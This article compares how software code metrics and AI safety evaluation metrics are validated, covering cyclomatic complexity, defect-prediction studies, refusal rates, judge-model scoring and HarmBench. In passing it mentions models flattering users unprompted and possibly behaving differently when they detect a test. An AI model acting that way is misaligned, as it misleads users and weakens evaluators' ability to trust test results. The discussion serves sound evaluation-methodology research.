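# Validated and unvalidated metrics in software engineering and in AI safety evaluation

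## What metrics and validation are

A metric is a rule that assigns a number to a program or an AI model, together with the procedure for computing that number. Since at least the 1970s, software engineers have used metrics to judge whether code will be hard to test or change, or prone to defects. AI developers and outside testers now use metrics to judge whether a language model will help with dangerous requests, deceive people or flatter them.

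A single tool can produce many metrics. Static analysis tools, which examine source code without running it, can measure one idea in several ways. SciTools' documentation for its tool Understand lists four variants of one complexity metric, along with the sum, maximum and average of each, for a total of sixteen metrics. In AI, an evaluation suite is a collection of tests whose scores a developer or tester reports together for one model. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an open-source suite that grew out of work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has 38 built-in scoring dimensions.

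Validation means gathering evidence that a metric supports a stated use. This is harder when there are many metrics. Briand, El Emam and Morasca (1995), in *Theoretical and Empirical Validation of Software Product Measures*, warned against studying a broad set of attributes without a reason for each, because a metric can correlate with the outcome being studied by chance alone. Testing forty metrics unrelated to defects at the usual 5% significance threshold would produce two "significant" correlations on average.

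### Code metrics

The function below, in the programming language Python, works out a delivery charge.

```
def delivery_charge(weight, express):
    # charge in euros
    if weight <= 0:
        return 0

    charge = 5
    if weight > 10 and express:
        charge = 20
    return charge
```

The simplest metric is lines of code. The function has nine lines if every line counts, eight without the blank line, and seven if the comment is also excluded. Putting the first `if` and its `return` on one line would lower the count again without changing what the program does. *Software Metrics and Multi-lingual Code* describes a variant, logical lines of code, that tries to remove this dependence on layout. The choice of counting rule matters more in large programs. According to *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement*, it can change the total by a factor of up to five within the same language.

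Cyclomatic complexity ignores length and looks at decisions. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, started from a drawing of the program as a graph. Each node is a block of statements that always run in sequence, and each edge is a possible move from one block to another. With *e* edges, *n* nodes and *p* separate pieces (one, for a single function), the complexity is

v = e − n + 2p

The delivery function has six nodes: the first test, the early return, the second test together with the assignment just before it, the assignment of 20, the final return, and a common exit. Seven edges connect them, so v = 7 − 6 + 2 = 3. McCabe also proved that v can be found by counting the decisions and adding one, so two `if` statements again give 3. But he preferred to count a condition joined by "and" as two decisions, because it is equivalent to one `if` inside another, which makes v = 4.

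Cyclomatic complexity is the number of linearly independent paths through a function, a minimal set from which one can build every route through the code. Adding ten plain assignments to the function would leave its complexity unchanged. McCabe pointed out that a 50-line program made of 25 consecutive `if` statements could have 33.5 million distinct paths, so a limit on length alone would let untestable code through. That program has a cyclomatic complexity of 26, and McCabe suggested an upper limit of 10, which he called "reasonable, but not magical."

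### Safety metrics

A refusal rate is just as easy to compute. A tester sends a model 200 prompts that ask for harmful help, classifies each reply as a refusal or not, and counts 188 refusals. The refusal rate is 188/200, or 94%. The prompts and the scoring rule make up a benchmark.

Most of the judgement comes before the division, when somebody has to write or choose the prompts and decide how to score a reply that refuses in its first sentence and then gives half the instructions. The figure is also subject to sampling error. If the 200 prompts were a random sample from a larger set of harmful requests, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 90% to 97%, but such prompts are usually not a random sample. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) found that most of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed rely on pass/fail proportions like this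 one. They recommend calling such a figure an observed frequency rather than a probability.

Other behaviours are hard to score as pass or fail, so testers often use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's output. Petri uses three models. An auditor model takes a short written instruction, invents a scenario from it and plays the user. The target model, which is the one being tested, replies for up to 30 turns by default. The judge then reads the transcript, scores each dimension from 1 to 10 and justifies the scores in writing, citing particular messages. One dimension is unprompted sycophancy, which is flattery or agreement that the target offers on its own initiative. A higher score is worse on this dimension, as on most. If the tester runs the same scenario three times and the judge gives 2, 3 and 7, Petri by default averages them to 4, a score that none of the three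 conversations received. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A judge score of 4 has no unit, unlike a count of four lines. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, the guide to reading Petri's output, advises users to compare runs scored under the same rubric and to put less weight on the absolute numbers, because judges are not perfectly calibrated across dimensions. A 6 for sycophancy need not be as bad as a 6 for another fault, and an 8 is not twice as bad as a 4. Yu and colleagues likewise note that a fall in an automated toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 does not necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm, since nobody has established how the scale relates to harm.

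### Internal and external attributes

Lines of code and cyclomatic complexity describe what *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement* calls internal attributes, which one can measure from the product alone. Two other common internal attributes are coupling, how much a program's modules depend on one another, and cohesion, how much the contents of one module belong together. External attributes also depend on the product's surroundings. For example, how often a program fails depends on the machine it runs on and how people use it, and the effort of maintaining it depends partly on who maintains it.

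Managers and users mostly care about external attributes, which become visible late, but internal attributes can be measured as soon as there is code. A team that tracks coupling during development is therefore generally using it as an early proxy for an external attribute, and the proxy is useful only if the two are related.

A similar distinction applies to a model's behaviour in tests and its behaviour in use. A tester can measure the refusal rate before the model is released. The production rate, which is how often the behaviour occurs in real use after release, also depends on who the customers are and what they ask for. Yu and colleagues make a rough estimate of exposure in real use by multiplying the share of test prompts in a category that the model failed to refuse by the share of real requests in that category. For Claude 3 Haiku, they use similar refusal rates of 97.8% on self-harm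 and 95.1% on hate and toxicity. In the real conversations they used as a reference, about 5 in 10,000 requests concerned self-harm and about 14 in 10,000 concerned hate and toxicity. The estimated exposure is therefore about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity, roughly a sixfold difference. This estimate assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts, which itself needs to be checked.

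The parallel with code is also limited. The delivery function contains two `if` statements no matter who examines it, but a model's reply can change with the wording of a prompt, with the randomness in how it generates text, and perhaps with whether the model detects that it is probably being tested. A line count therefore measures the code itself, while a refusal rate measures a sample of behaviour under one set of conditions. This gives the safety metric an additional source of error, because the sample may not represent how the model behaves under other conditions.

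### Reliability and validity

A construct is the attribute that a metric is meant to measure, such as maintainability or the refusal of harmful requests. A criterion is an outcome that matters in itself and can be used to check the metric, such as defects found in use or harmful help that a model gives after release. Criteria can also mislead. *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement* reports that several Hewlett Packard systems with no recorded defects after release turned out never to have been used. A model with few reported incidents might likewise have few users, or few who report anything.

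Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when it is repeated or when the tool or rater changes. The choice between 3 and 4 for the delivery function is a minor example of unreliability. In *Comparability of Software Metrics and Estimating the Strength of Software Protections*, Kochberger, Haindl and colleagues compared 12 tools and found that line counts were mostly close, but results for some other metrics differed too much to compare sensibly. In safety evaluation, the rater is often a judge model. For a trial benchmark on adolescent mental health, Yu and colleagues checked an AI judge against an expert on 30 sampled items, and the two agreed exactly on 77%. Some of that disagreement may be hard to remove. Safety constructs are normative and depend on context, as *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) observes, so two careful raters can differ over the right answer.

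High reliability does not make a number valid. A bathroom scale that shows 80.0 kg every morning for a person who weighs 77 kg is perfectly reliable but biased by 3 kg. Macmillan's *Measurements, accurate and inaccurate*, a page from a statistics textbook, distinguishes this kind of error from invalidity, since using a scale to measure weight is valid even if the scale is faulty. Reading the display as a measure of fitness would be invalid, and repairing the scale would not change that. A refusal benchmark can fail in the same way. A broken model that answers every message with "I can't help with that" will score 100% on the 200 harmful prompts every time, but the score is no evidence that it can tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

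Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is named after. Lines of code measure length well. Cyclomatic complexity is a more doubtful measure of complexity in the everyday sense of code that is hard to work with. In *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric*, Shepperd argued that in many programs it is merely a proxy for lines of code, and that line count is often the better measure.

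*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines what can be inferred from a model's score on HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to elicit harmful behaviour, as scored by the HELM Safety suite. The data are the prompts that a model passed or failed, and the claim is that a higher-scoring model refuses harmful requests more consistently. Inferring the claim from the data requires an assumption, called the warrant, that a single tendency to refuse drives all the answers. Of the 398 items analysed, 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text, and success on these depends mostly on what the model memorised in training. A model that failed only those 100 items would score about 75%, the same as a model that failed only 100 requests for help with things like weapons or hacking. Across 81 models, a statistical model with separate abilities for copyright items,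 direct requests and requests inside a longer scenario predicted the answers better than one with a single ability, so the warrant does not hold for that score.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts a criterion measured later. To test it for code, one would compute the complexity of every module at release, count the defects in each over the following year, and check whether the modules ranked as more complex had more defects. McCabe's early evidence fell well short of this. For 24 Fortran subroutines from a graphics system, the ranking by complexity closely matched a reliability ranking by the project's members. But the members had picked the subroutines because they were troublesome, their ranking was an opinion rather than a later count of failures, and McCabe gave no comparison with subroutine length. For AI, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) states the question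 as whether a score predicts performance in real-world deployment. For the refusal rate, that means comparing the 94% with how the model responds to harmful requests from actual users in the months after release.

### Unvalidated and invalid metrics

A metric is unvalidated for a particular use if nobody has tested it for that use, and invalid if there is evidence against using it that way. The two are easy to confuse, especially when a list of validated metrics leaves out both.

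*Do internal software quality tools measure validated metrics?* (Nilson, Antinyan and Gren, 2019) counts a metric as validated only if it correlates with an external attribute, such as defects or maintainability, and a programmer can improve the code by changing it. Nilson, Antinyan and Gren excluded metrics on which studies disagreed. They also excluded lines of code, although it usually correlates with defects, because programs consist of lines and one cannot remove defects by removing lines. They add that the same metric may be perfectly good for estimating maintenance effort. A metric missing from their final list might therefore be untested, disputed, or well supported for another purpose.

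Evidence against a metric also applies to a particular use. Stewart and colleagues reject reading the HarmBench score as a measure of a single tendency to refuse, but they allow that a composite score can still rank models on overall safety, and that narrower claims about particular kinds of request can hold. The evidence also depends on which models are tested. On three other refusal datasets in HELM Safety, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, with almost every model passing almost every item. Those datasets may still measure refusal well in weaker models, but they can hardly distinguish between the models in that pool, and a buyer would learn very little from a 94% refusal rate about which one to choose.

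## How software metrics are validated and what the studies found

Someone who proposes a code metric has to show that it behaves like the attribute it is meant to measure and that it tracks something developers or users care about. Briand and colleagues call these theoretical and empirical validation, and count a metric as valid only if it passes both. El Emam's *A Methodology for Validating Software Product Metrics* (2000) adds that a new metric should improve on existing ones, for example by predicting faults better or being available earlier. El Emam treats empirical validity as a matter of degree. Each study that fails to refute a metric raises confidence in it, but no number of studies can prove it valid. He also observes that many organisations adopt metrics before there is convincing evidence for them.

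### Theoretical validation

If one person is visibly taller than another, any measure of height must give the taller person the larger number. Briand and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure. The analyst first writes down what people agree on about the attribute, without using numbers, as relations between programs such as "at least as large as". The analyst then picks a metric μ and checks that the numbers preserve every relation. For size, this means that for any programs A and B,

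A is at least as large as B if and only if μ(A) ≥ μ(B)

Measurement theorists call this the representation condition. Other relations concern combining programs. Joining two programs end to end should give a program at least as large as either, joining them in the opposite order should give the same size, and an empty program should be smaller than any other. Lines of code meets all of these. The nine-line delivery function joined to a six-line function gives 15 lines in either order, and an empty file has none. Average line length fails because adding a file of 20-character lines to a file of 40-character lines makes the program larger but lowers the average.

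The same theory limits which arithmetic makes sense. A temperature of 50 °F is not twice as hot as 25 °F, although the step from 50 to 60 equals the step from 60 to 70. An average is meaningful only if equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in the attribute, so averaging judge scores of 2, 3 and 7 is open to question.

Complexity is harder to measure than size because people disagree about what it is. In 1988 Elaine Weyuker proposed nine properties that a complexity metric should have. In *Software Metrics Validation Criteria* (2010), Meneely, Smith and Williams found that her paper was the most cited work in the literature they reviewed, and that other researchers had contested it intensely.

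Cyclomatic complexity has some of Weyuker's properties. Renaming a program's variables does not change its cyclomatic complexity, and a whole program is never less complex than one of its parts. But Weyuker also wanted only finitely many programs to share any one value, and infinitely many can, because adding plain assignments to a program leaves the metric unchanged. She wanted the order of statements to matter, but reordering them does not change cyclomatic complexity as long as the decisions stay the same. She also wanted the metric to reflect how two pieces of code interact, but joining two pieces only adds up their decisions, however heavily the second depends on variables the first sets.

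These failures count against cyclomatic complexity only if the properties are right, and Kitchenham, Pfleeger and Fenton argued in 1995 that several are not. They argued that the properties about parts and wholes and about interaction assume a particular type of scale, which a general test of validity should not do. They also thought the property about statement order confused a program's correctness with its structure. Fenton, writing alone, objected that the list combines incompatible views of complexity. He also held that the complexities of a program's parts must sum to that of the whole, while Briand and colleagues held that they need not.

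Theoretical validation can therefore show that a metric does not fit a given definition, but it cannot settle which definition to use. Kitchenham and her co-authors suggested an empirical check, asking developers whether they agree about which programs have more of the attribute. If they disagree, there may be no single construct for the metric to measure.

### Testing a metric against a criterion

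Suppose a team has 20 modules and flags those with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. A year later, the team looks up which modules were faulty.

| | Faulty | Not faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Precision is the share of flagged modules that are faulty, here 6/8 or 75%. Recall is the share of faulty modules that the rule flagged, also 6/8 or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of fault-free modules that the rule flagged, 2/12 or about 17%. Eight modules picked at random would include about three faulty ones on average, so the rule does better than guessing. A split this uneven would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

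Precision also depends on how common faults are. If a second project had 2,000 modules, 100 of them faulty, and the rule kept its 75% recall and 17% false alarm rate, it would flag 75 faulty modules and about 317 sound ones, so precision would drop to 19%. The metric would separate faulty from sound modules as well as before, but a reviewer would have to read about five flagged modules to find a faulty one.

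In research, flags usually come from several metrics combined in a statistical model. El Emam (2001), in *Object-Oriented Metrics*, gives an example for a program in Java, an object-oriented language. Programmers in such languages organise code into classes, each of which bundles some data with the functions, called methods, that work on it. A class can also inherit data and methods from a parent class. The model estimates the probability π that a class contains a fault as

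π = 1 / (1 + e^−(−3.97 + 0.464a + 1.47c + 1.06d))

where *a* is the number of data attributes in the class, *c* is the number of other classes whose methods take this class as a parameter, and *d* is how many levels down the inheritance tree it sits. A class with *a* = 2, *c* = 1 and *d* = 1 gets π = 0.37. The same class at the top of the tree, with *d* = 0, gets 0.17. The researchers calibrated the model to flag anything above 0.33, so it would flag only the deeper class. A higher cut-off would flag fewer classes, and would usually raise precision at the expense of recall.

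Some teams set cut-offs without any data on faults. El Emam describes a proposal to treat the top 20% of values as suspect. Such a rule flags about a fifth of the classes in any system, however well or badly designed, so a flag alone doesn't show whether a class is bad in absolute terms.

### Six criteria and the IEEE standard

A metric might be used for more than separating faulty modules from sound ones. Norman Schneidewind distinguished six validity criteria in *Methodology For Validating Software Metrics* (1992), and IEEE (1992) included his methodology in its standard 1061. The standard renames the association criterion "correlation" and the repeatability criterion "reliability". *Software Quality Metrics*, a course page that reproduces much of the standard, gives an invented example for each of the six criteria. Most of the examples check the metric against mean time to failure, the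 average time a program runs before it fails.

| Criterion | What the metric must do | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Vary in a straight line with the criterion | Complexity and reliability correlate at 0.9. The square, 0.81, exceeds a threshold of 0.7 |
| Consistency | Rank components in the same order as the criterion | Components that run 1,500, 1,000 and 800 hours before failing have complexities of 3, 5 and 7 |
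| Discriminative power | Separate good components from bad ones at a cut-off | A complexity cut-off of 10 separates components above and below 1,000 hours. The chi-square statistic is 5, above the required 3.84 |
| Tracking | Change when the criterion changes over time | Time to failure rises from 1,000 to 1,500 hours while complexity falls from 8 to 6 |
| Predictability | Forecast a later value closely enough | The forecast is 1,200 hours and the actual figure 1,000, a 20% error against a limit of 25% |
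| Repeatability | Pass the other tests often enough | The required success rate is 80%, and predictions are close enough for at least 80 of 100 components |

A metric can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose the higher delivery charge should also have applied to express parcels of exactly 10 kg. Changing `>` to `>=` in the delivery function would fix that fault without changing the line count or the cyclomatic complexity. Both metrics would fail to track the repair, though either might still rank modules well. The 20-module example tests only discriminative power. The metric passes that test with a chi-square statistic of 6.8, but this result gives no reason to use it to monitor progress from month to month.

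The standard permits a metric only for the uses whose validation tests it has passed. If a metric passes only the tracking test, a team may use it only for tracking. The standard instructs teams to "use only validated metrics" when assessing products and processes, but they should keep unvalidated metrics as candidates for later analysis. They should also record where others have used each metric and which criteria it met there, and validate it again before using it in a new environment. The project that supplies the validation data should resemble the one that will use the metric in size, type of application, tools and engineers' skills.

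One weakness is that users choose their own thresholds, so two teams can reach opposite verdicts from the same data. The example threshold of 0.7 for association is also demanding, since it requires a correlation above 0.83. El Emam expects the relationship between code structure and faults to be fairly weak, because tight schedules, changing requirements and even a programmer's cold also cause mistakes. A team that applied 0.7 strictly would probably reject most code metrics, including some that would help it decide where to look for faults first.

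IEEE published a revised edition of the standard (IEEE, 1998), reaffirmed it in 2009, and made it inactive on 5 March 2020. Its status is "Inactive-Reserved", which IEEE gives to standards that nobody has revised within ten years, so the change does not imply that engineers had examined the method and rejected it.

Schneidewind (1997), in *MCTSSA Software Reliability Handbook*, applied the discriminative power test to Space Shuttle flight software. His criterion was whether a module had any discrepancy reports, which record departures from the requirements. He computed 13 metrics for each of 100 modules chosen at random from the software's 1,397, then looked for the cut-off on each metric that best separated modules with reports from those without.

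The number of comments was the best single metric. With a cut-off of 38 comments, the share of modules at or below the cut-off was 58.5 percentage points higher among modules without reports than among modules with reports. The corresponding gap was 48.7 points for the number of edges in the control graph, which is used to calculate cyclomatic complexity. Comments and statements together also indicated quality better than the complexity metrics did.

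The comment count works here as a way to choose Shuttle modules for inspection. It would fail the requirement of Nilson, Antinyan and Gren that a programmer can improve the code by changing the metric, because deleting comments does not repair a module. By "rejecting" a module, Schneidewind meant giving it priority attention, starting with whether its high value followed naturally from what the module had to do. He also applied the cut-offs to three more random samples, but these came from the same software, so they could not show whether a cut-off of 38 comments would work for other software.

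### The problem of direct measures

Each of the six criteria compares a metric with something else, which has to be measured first. For this, the IEEE standard uses "direct metrics", which do not depend on a measure of any other attribute. Its example for reliability is mean time to failure. Direct metrics are presumed valid, and the other metrics are checked against them.

Kaner and Bond (2004), in *Software Engineering Metrics*, argue that mean time to failure is not a direct measure. The mean may combine a professional secretary, whose word processor hardly ever fails, with an occasional typist, who uses it in odd ways and sees it fail often, and so describe neither of them. Time is also ambiguous, because a failure every two weeks means one in 140 minutes of use for somebody who runs the program ten minutes a day, and one in 336 hours for somebody who never turns it off.

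Even "failure" needs a definition. Kaner and Bond describe a word processor from 1981 in which typing LS scrolled by a sentence and DL deleted a line, but DS deleted the whole screen. Some users typed DS to delete a sentence and lost hours of work, since there was no undo command. The designers had intended this behaviour, and the manual documented it. The program's measured reliability depends on whether this behaviour counts as a failure, which cannot be determined from the code.

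They conclude that all metrics need validation, including the supposedly direct ones, and need more of it when the stakes are higher. Their argument also applies to the fault counts used in most validation studies, because a fault is counted only if somebody finds it. If testers look harder at modules that seem complicated, complexity will correlate with recorded faults even if the simple modules contain just as many. Metrics can still be validated, but one tested against faults found by testers has been validated only for those faults, and may be worse at predicting the failures that users experience.

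### Why researchers disagree about validation

Meneely and colleagues tried to collect every criterion that researchers had proposed for judging a software metric. They screened 2,288 search results by title, abstract and full text, and kept 20 papers. After merging identical criteria, they had 47. Most of the discussion of these criteria took place between 1987 and 1995.

Criteria for validating software metrics include Schneidewind's six and Weyuker's properties. Other criteria concern whether a manager can act on the metric, whether collecting it saves more money than it costs, whether it still predicts anything after controlling for program size, and whether developers can manipulate it. Terminology also varies. Meneely and colleagues use "construct validity" for whether the measuring procedure and tool are sound, and "internal validity" for whether the metric captures the attribute it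 is meant to measure. The latter is closer to what psychologists mean by construct validity.

Some of the criteria contradict each other, so the list can't be used as a checklist. Researchers also disagree about how much weight to give a criterion. Weyuker offered her properties as desirable, but Kitchenham and her co-authors criticised them as claims about what is necessary. None of the 20 papers offers a set of criteria sufficient to establish that a metric is valid. Schneidewind came closest, according to critics who read him as implying that empirical tests were enough.

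Meneely and colleagues trace these disputes to two views of what metrics are for. On the goal-driven view, a metric is a tool for making decisions about a project, and small theoretical defects do not matter if the decisions improve. On the theory-driven view, a metric should help people understand software, and a number that violates the representation condition is not worth testing further. A goal-driven engineer would be happy to use the Shuttle comment count because it identifies the troubled modules, while a theory-driven researcher would want to know what attribute it measures and why that attribute should correlate with discrepancies. Without that explanation, the engineer cannot tell when the relationship will stop holding.

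They advise choosing criteria that fit the metric's intended use. This is sensible, but it also lets someone who proposes a metric pick the tests it is likely to pass. One of the 47 criteria, "a priori validity", would limit this by requiring the researcher to state the expected relationship before looking for the correlation.

### The record on predicting defects

The most studied code metrics are six that Chidamber and Kemerer proposed for object-oriented programs in 1994. By 2001, according to El Emam, most commercial tools for collecting metrics included them. *A Validation of Object-Oriented Design Metrics as Quality Indicators* (Basili, Briand and Melo, 1995) is an early test of these metrics and appeared as a journal article in 1996.

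Basili and colleagues randomly divided graduate students at the University of Maryland into eight teams, and each team wrote a C++ system for a video rental business from the same requirements. Experienced professionals from outside the teams then tested all eight systems and recorded the faults. The study covered 180 classes, of which 58 had at least one fault. For each metric separately, Basili and colleagues estimated whether classes with higher values were more likely to have a fault.

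| Metric | What it counted in this study | Relationship with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted methods per class | Methods defined in the class | More methods, more faults, but weak overall (p = 0.06) |
| Depth of inheritance tree | Ancestors of the class | Deeper classes had more faults (p < 0.001) |
| Number of children | Classes that inherit directly from it | More children, fewer faults (p < 0.001) |
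| Coupling between objects | Other classes whose methods or data it uses | More coupling, more faults (p < 0.001) |
| Response for a class | Functions that its methods call directly | More calls, more faults (p < 0.001) |
| Lack of cohesion | Pairs of methods sharing no data, minus pairs that share some, with a minimum of zero | None detected |

They concluded that five of the six metrics were useful predictors. One of the five was the number of children, although classes with more children had fewer faults, the opposite of what they had expected. They attributed this to reuse, because the students had often taken classes with many children unchanged from a library, and reused code had fewer faults. The number of children may predict faults in these systems, but the result does not support the theory behind the metric. The sixth metric, lack of cohesion, failed because its definition turns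 every negative result into zero. More than half the classes scored zero, so the metric could hardly distinguish between them.

Basili and colleagues then combined the metrics into one model and compared it with a model built from conventional code metrics: the depth of nested statements, the number of function declarations and the number of function calls. The counts below come from their classification results. The summary table in their report swaps the two recall figures.

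| | Object-oriented model | Code metrics model |
|---|---|---|
| Classes flagged, of 180 | 80 | 112 |
| Faulty classes flagged, of 58 | 48 | 51 |
| Precision | 60% | 46% |
| Recall | 83% | 88% |
| False alarm rate | 26% | 50% |
| Faults in the flagged classes, of 268 | 250 | 231 |

The 80 classes flagged by the object-oriented model included 48 faulty ones, compared with about 26 expected in 80 classes chosen at random. The code metrics found 51 faulty classes, but required inspecting 112. The object-oriented model also did better on classes with many faults, where inspection is most useful.

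These figures may not hold for other software. Basili and colleagues fitted the model to the same 180 classes on which they scored it, which usually makes a model look more accurate than it would be on new data. In Meneely and colleagues' terms, this is evidence of association, because a test of predictability would check the model on data not used to build it. The object-oriented model also had an input that the code metrics model lacked, the degree to which a class was reused. Reuse was itself a strong predictor, so some of the advantage may not come from the Chidamber-Kemerer metrics. Students wrote all eight systems, which did the same job, and the study counted faults found in testing rather than in use. Larger classes also have more room for faults, so size alone could produce part of the correlation.

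Earlier work by Li and Henry, cited by Basili and colleagues, used a different criterion. In two commercial systems, the same suite of metrics helped to predict how often maintainers changed each class. *Software Fault Prediction Metrics* (Radjenović, Heričko and colleagues, 2013) systematically reviewed 106 papers published between 1991 and 2011. The Chidamber-Kemerer metrics were the most common, and object-oriented metrics generally predicted faults better than traditional measures of size and complexity. For faults that appeared after release, however, the best predictors tended to be process metrics, which describe how people developed the code, such as how often they changed a file, and can't be measured from the finished source code alone.

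Jabangwe, Börstler and colleagues (2015) reviewed 99 studies of object-oriented metrics and counted how often each metric had a significant relationship with an external attribute. Measures of complexity, cohesion, size and coupling had a better record than measures of inheritance, for both reliability and maintainability. This only partly agrees with the Maryland experiment, where inheritance depth was a strong predictor and the lack-of-cohesion metric was useless. Counting significant results is a crude method, because it gives a small study as much weight as a large one and a weak relationship as much weight as a strong one. Few studies looked at other attributes, and a good record on these two gives no reason to trust the same metrics for, say, security. Jabangwe and colleagues called for research on a wider range of attributes.

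The quality of reporting limits what any review can conclude. *A Systematic Literature Review on Fault Prediction Performance in Software Engineering* (Hall, Beecham and colleagues, 2012) found 208 fault prediction studies from 2000 to 2010, but only 36 gave enough information about their context and methods to be included in the synthesis. The other 172 may well have been sound, but a reader could not tell when their results would hold.

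### Transfer between projects

Most organisations want to use a metric on a project that has no fault data yet, so the evidence must come from elsewhere. In 1999, Briand and Wüst repeated a university study of coupling and cohesion on an industrial system, in *Investigating Quality Factors in Object-Oriented Designs*. Many of the findings were the same. In both settings, for example, how often a class called methods was an important factor in whether it had faults. Other relationships changed, and Briand and Wüst concluded that organisations need to build models relating metrics to faults from their own data.

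Nagappan, Ball and Zeller (2006), in *Mining Metrics to Predict Component Failures*, studied failures after release in five Microsoft systems. In each system they found complexity metrics that correlated with failures, but no single set of metrics worked for all five. Models built on one system could help predict failures in another if the two were similar. These results support the general idea that complicated code fails more often, but a manager who picks one metric from the literature cannot count on it to correlate with failures in their own system.

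*Cross-project Defect Prediction* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009), the largest early test of transfer, found much worse results. It built models on some projects and applied them to others, making 622 predictions across 12 real applications. A prediction counted as successful if precision, recall and accuracy (the share of all classifications that were correct) were each above 75%. Only 21 of the 622, or 3.4%, succeeded. This standard was fairly high, since the rule in the 20-module example, with precision and recall of exactly 75%, would have just missed it but would still be useful to a team with limited time for inspections. However, even choosing projects from the same domain or with the same development process did not make the predictions reliable. A model built on the web browser Firefox worked for Internet Explorer, but one built on Internet Explorer did poorly on Firefox.

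A model can fail to transfer to a second project even when its metric is still related to faults there. The second project may have fewer faults, which lowers precision, or larger classes, which puts more of them above the old cut-off. The team may then be able to keep the metric and recalibrate the model, but to find out it needs fault data from its own project or from one shown to be similar enough.

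## What static analysis tools report compared with what has been validated

Static analysis tools have built-in metrics, so a team can read dozens of them on the first day, before it has any fault data of its own. Nilson and colleagues examined how many of these metrics have support in published studies. They searched for papers on validated metrics, found 567, and kept 292. Those papers had tested 30 metrics, and they accepted 12. They also searched the internet for tools, found about 130, and examined six.

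### Metrics offered and metrics accepted

The 12 metrics that Nilson and colleagues accept as "somehow validated" passed two tests: they correlate with an external attribute, and programmers can change them to improve the code. Cyclomatic complexity and lines of code pass the first test but, in their judgement, fail the second. The delivery function, which has two `if` statements and a complexity of 3, illustrates a possible reason. Moving the second `if` into its own function would leave two functions with a complexity of 2 each. This would lower the highest value but raise the total from 3 to 4, and the program would still make both decisions because the pricing rule requires them. Nilson and colleagues accept that cyclomatic complexity can help in judging how hard code is to test.

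Seven of the 12 accepted metrics measure cohesion. The other five are depth of inheritance, coupling between objects, response for a class, nesting depth (how many control statements sit inside one another), and fan-in and fan-out, which count the functions that call a given function and the functions it calls.

| Tool | Metrics offered | Accepted metrics | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA-C | 66 | 1 | Nesting depth |
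| Understand | 102 | 6 | Fan-in, fan-out, depth of inheritance, response for a class, coupling between objects, lack of cohesion |
| CPPDepend | 40 | 2 | Depth of inheritance, lack of cohesion |
| SonarQube | 59 | 0 | |
| Eclipse Metrics Plugin | 28 | 2 | Depth of inheritance, lack of cohesion |
| SourceMonitor | 12 | 2 | Depth of inheritance, nesting depth |

Together the tools offer 307 metrics, and 13 of these, about 4%, are on the accepted list. Both totals count a metric once for each tool that offers it, so depth of inheritance accounts for four of the 13.

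### How well the count holds up

The tools look worse than they are because seven of the 12 accepted metrics measure cohesion. The six accepted metrics that none of the tools report are all cohesion metrics, and few teams need seven of those. If cohesion counted as one metric, the list would have six entries, with fan-in and fan-out still sharing one, and Understand would offer five of the six.

The list also departs from the study's own rules. Nilson and colleagues write that at least two papers support each accepted metric, but their table shows only one for LCOM4, a variant of the lack-of-cohesion metric. Their rules exclude any metric on which papers disagreed, but they accepted the original lack-of-cohesion metric even though Basili and colleagues, whom they cite, had detected no relationship between it and faults.

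Dropping every metric with conflicting results is questionable because it favours metrics that few people have studied. A metric with one favourable paper cannot have conflicting results, and conflict becomes more likely as more papers are published. Weighted methods per class has nine papers and is not on the list. According to Nilson and colleagues' summary of the review by Jabangwe and colleagues, the metrics with the strongest links to reliability and maintainability were lines of code, weighted methods per class, response for a class and coupling between objects. Of these, only response for a class and coupling between objects made the list. Nilson and colleagues explain why they rejected lines of code and cyclomatic complexity, but give no individual reasons for the other 16 rejected metrics.

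The number of papers that tested metrics is also unclear. The table of 30 metrics gives the number of papers behind each. These counts add up to 102, and a paper that tested several metrics may be counted more than once, so at most 102 of the 292 papers contributed to the table. The study describes the 292 in one place as papers that tested metrics, and in another as the papers left after excluding subjects such as medicine and agriculture. The second description fits the table better.

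The second test, whether changing a metric improves the code, rests on judgement. Nilson and colleagues acknowledge that correlation is not causation, and say they assume a causal effect as a starting point for practitioners. A programmer can reduce nesting depth, for instance by joining two conditions with "and", but the study provides no evidence that code rewritten this way has fewer faults. Lines of code can also be reduced somewhat, since deleting duplicated code shortens a program without changing what it does.

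The total of 307 includes numbers that were never meant to predict quality. For example, SonarSource's *Understanding measures and metrics*, the documentation for a 2025 version of SonarQube, lists the numbers of files and skipped tests and the time the tests take to run. These are useful records of a project, and it would be odd to call them failed predictors of defects.

The six tools also do not represent the other 120 or so. According to the study's own tables, none of the selected tools meets all six selection criteria. SonarQube offers no accepted metric, QA-C is neither free nor available as a trial, and the other four do not integrate with version control systems.

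The main observation holds despite these problems. If the papers tested only 30 metrics, then at least 72 of Understand's 102 metrics and 36 of QA-C's 66 are either untested in those papers or variants of a tested metric, such as its average or maximum. The 4% is better read as the share of reported metrics that one particular list would recommend programmers try to improve. It is not a reliable estimate of how many reported metrics predict anything, since counting lines of code and cyclomatic complexity once for each tool would alone raise it to 25 of 307, or 8%.

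### The same metric in different tools

Nilson and colleagues matched metrics to tools by name, and could not always tell whether a tool followed the original definition. They counted the doubtful cases as accepted because there were so few matches. They also say they checked whether the tools gave consistent results on open-source projects, but their paper does not include the results. A student thesis by the first author, Nilsson's *A Comparative Case Study on Tools for Internal Software Quality Measures* (2019), also covered consistency and recommended Understand and QA-C. QA-C has only one accepted metric, so the recommendation was evidently based more on other qualities.

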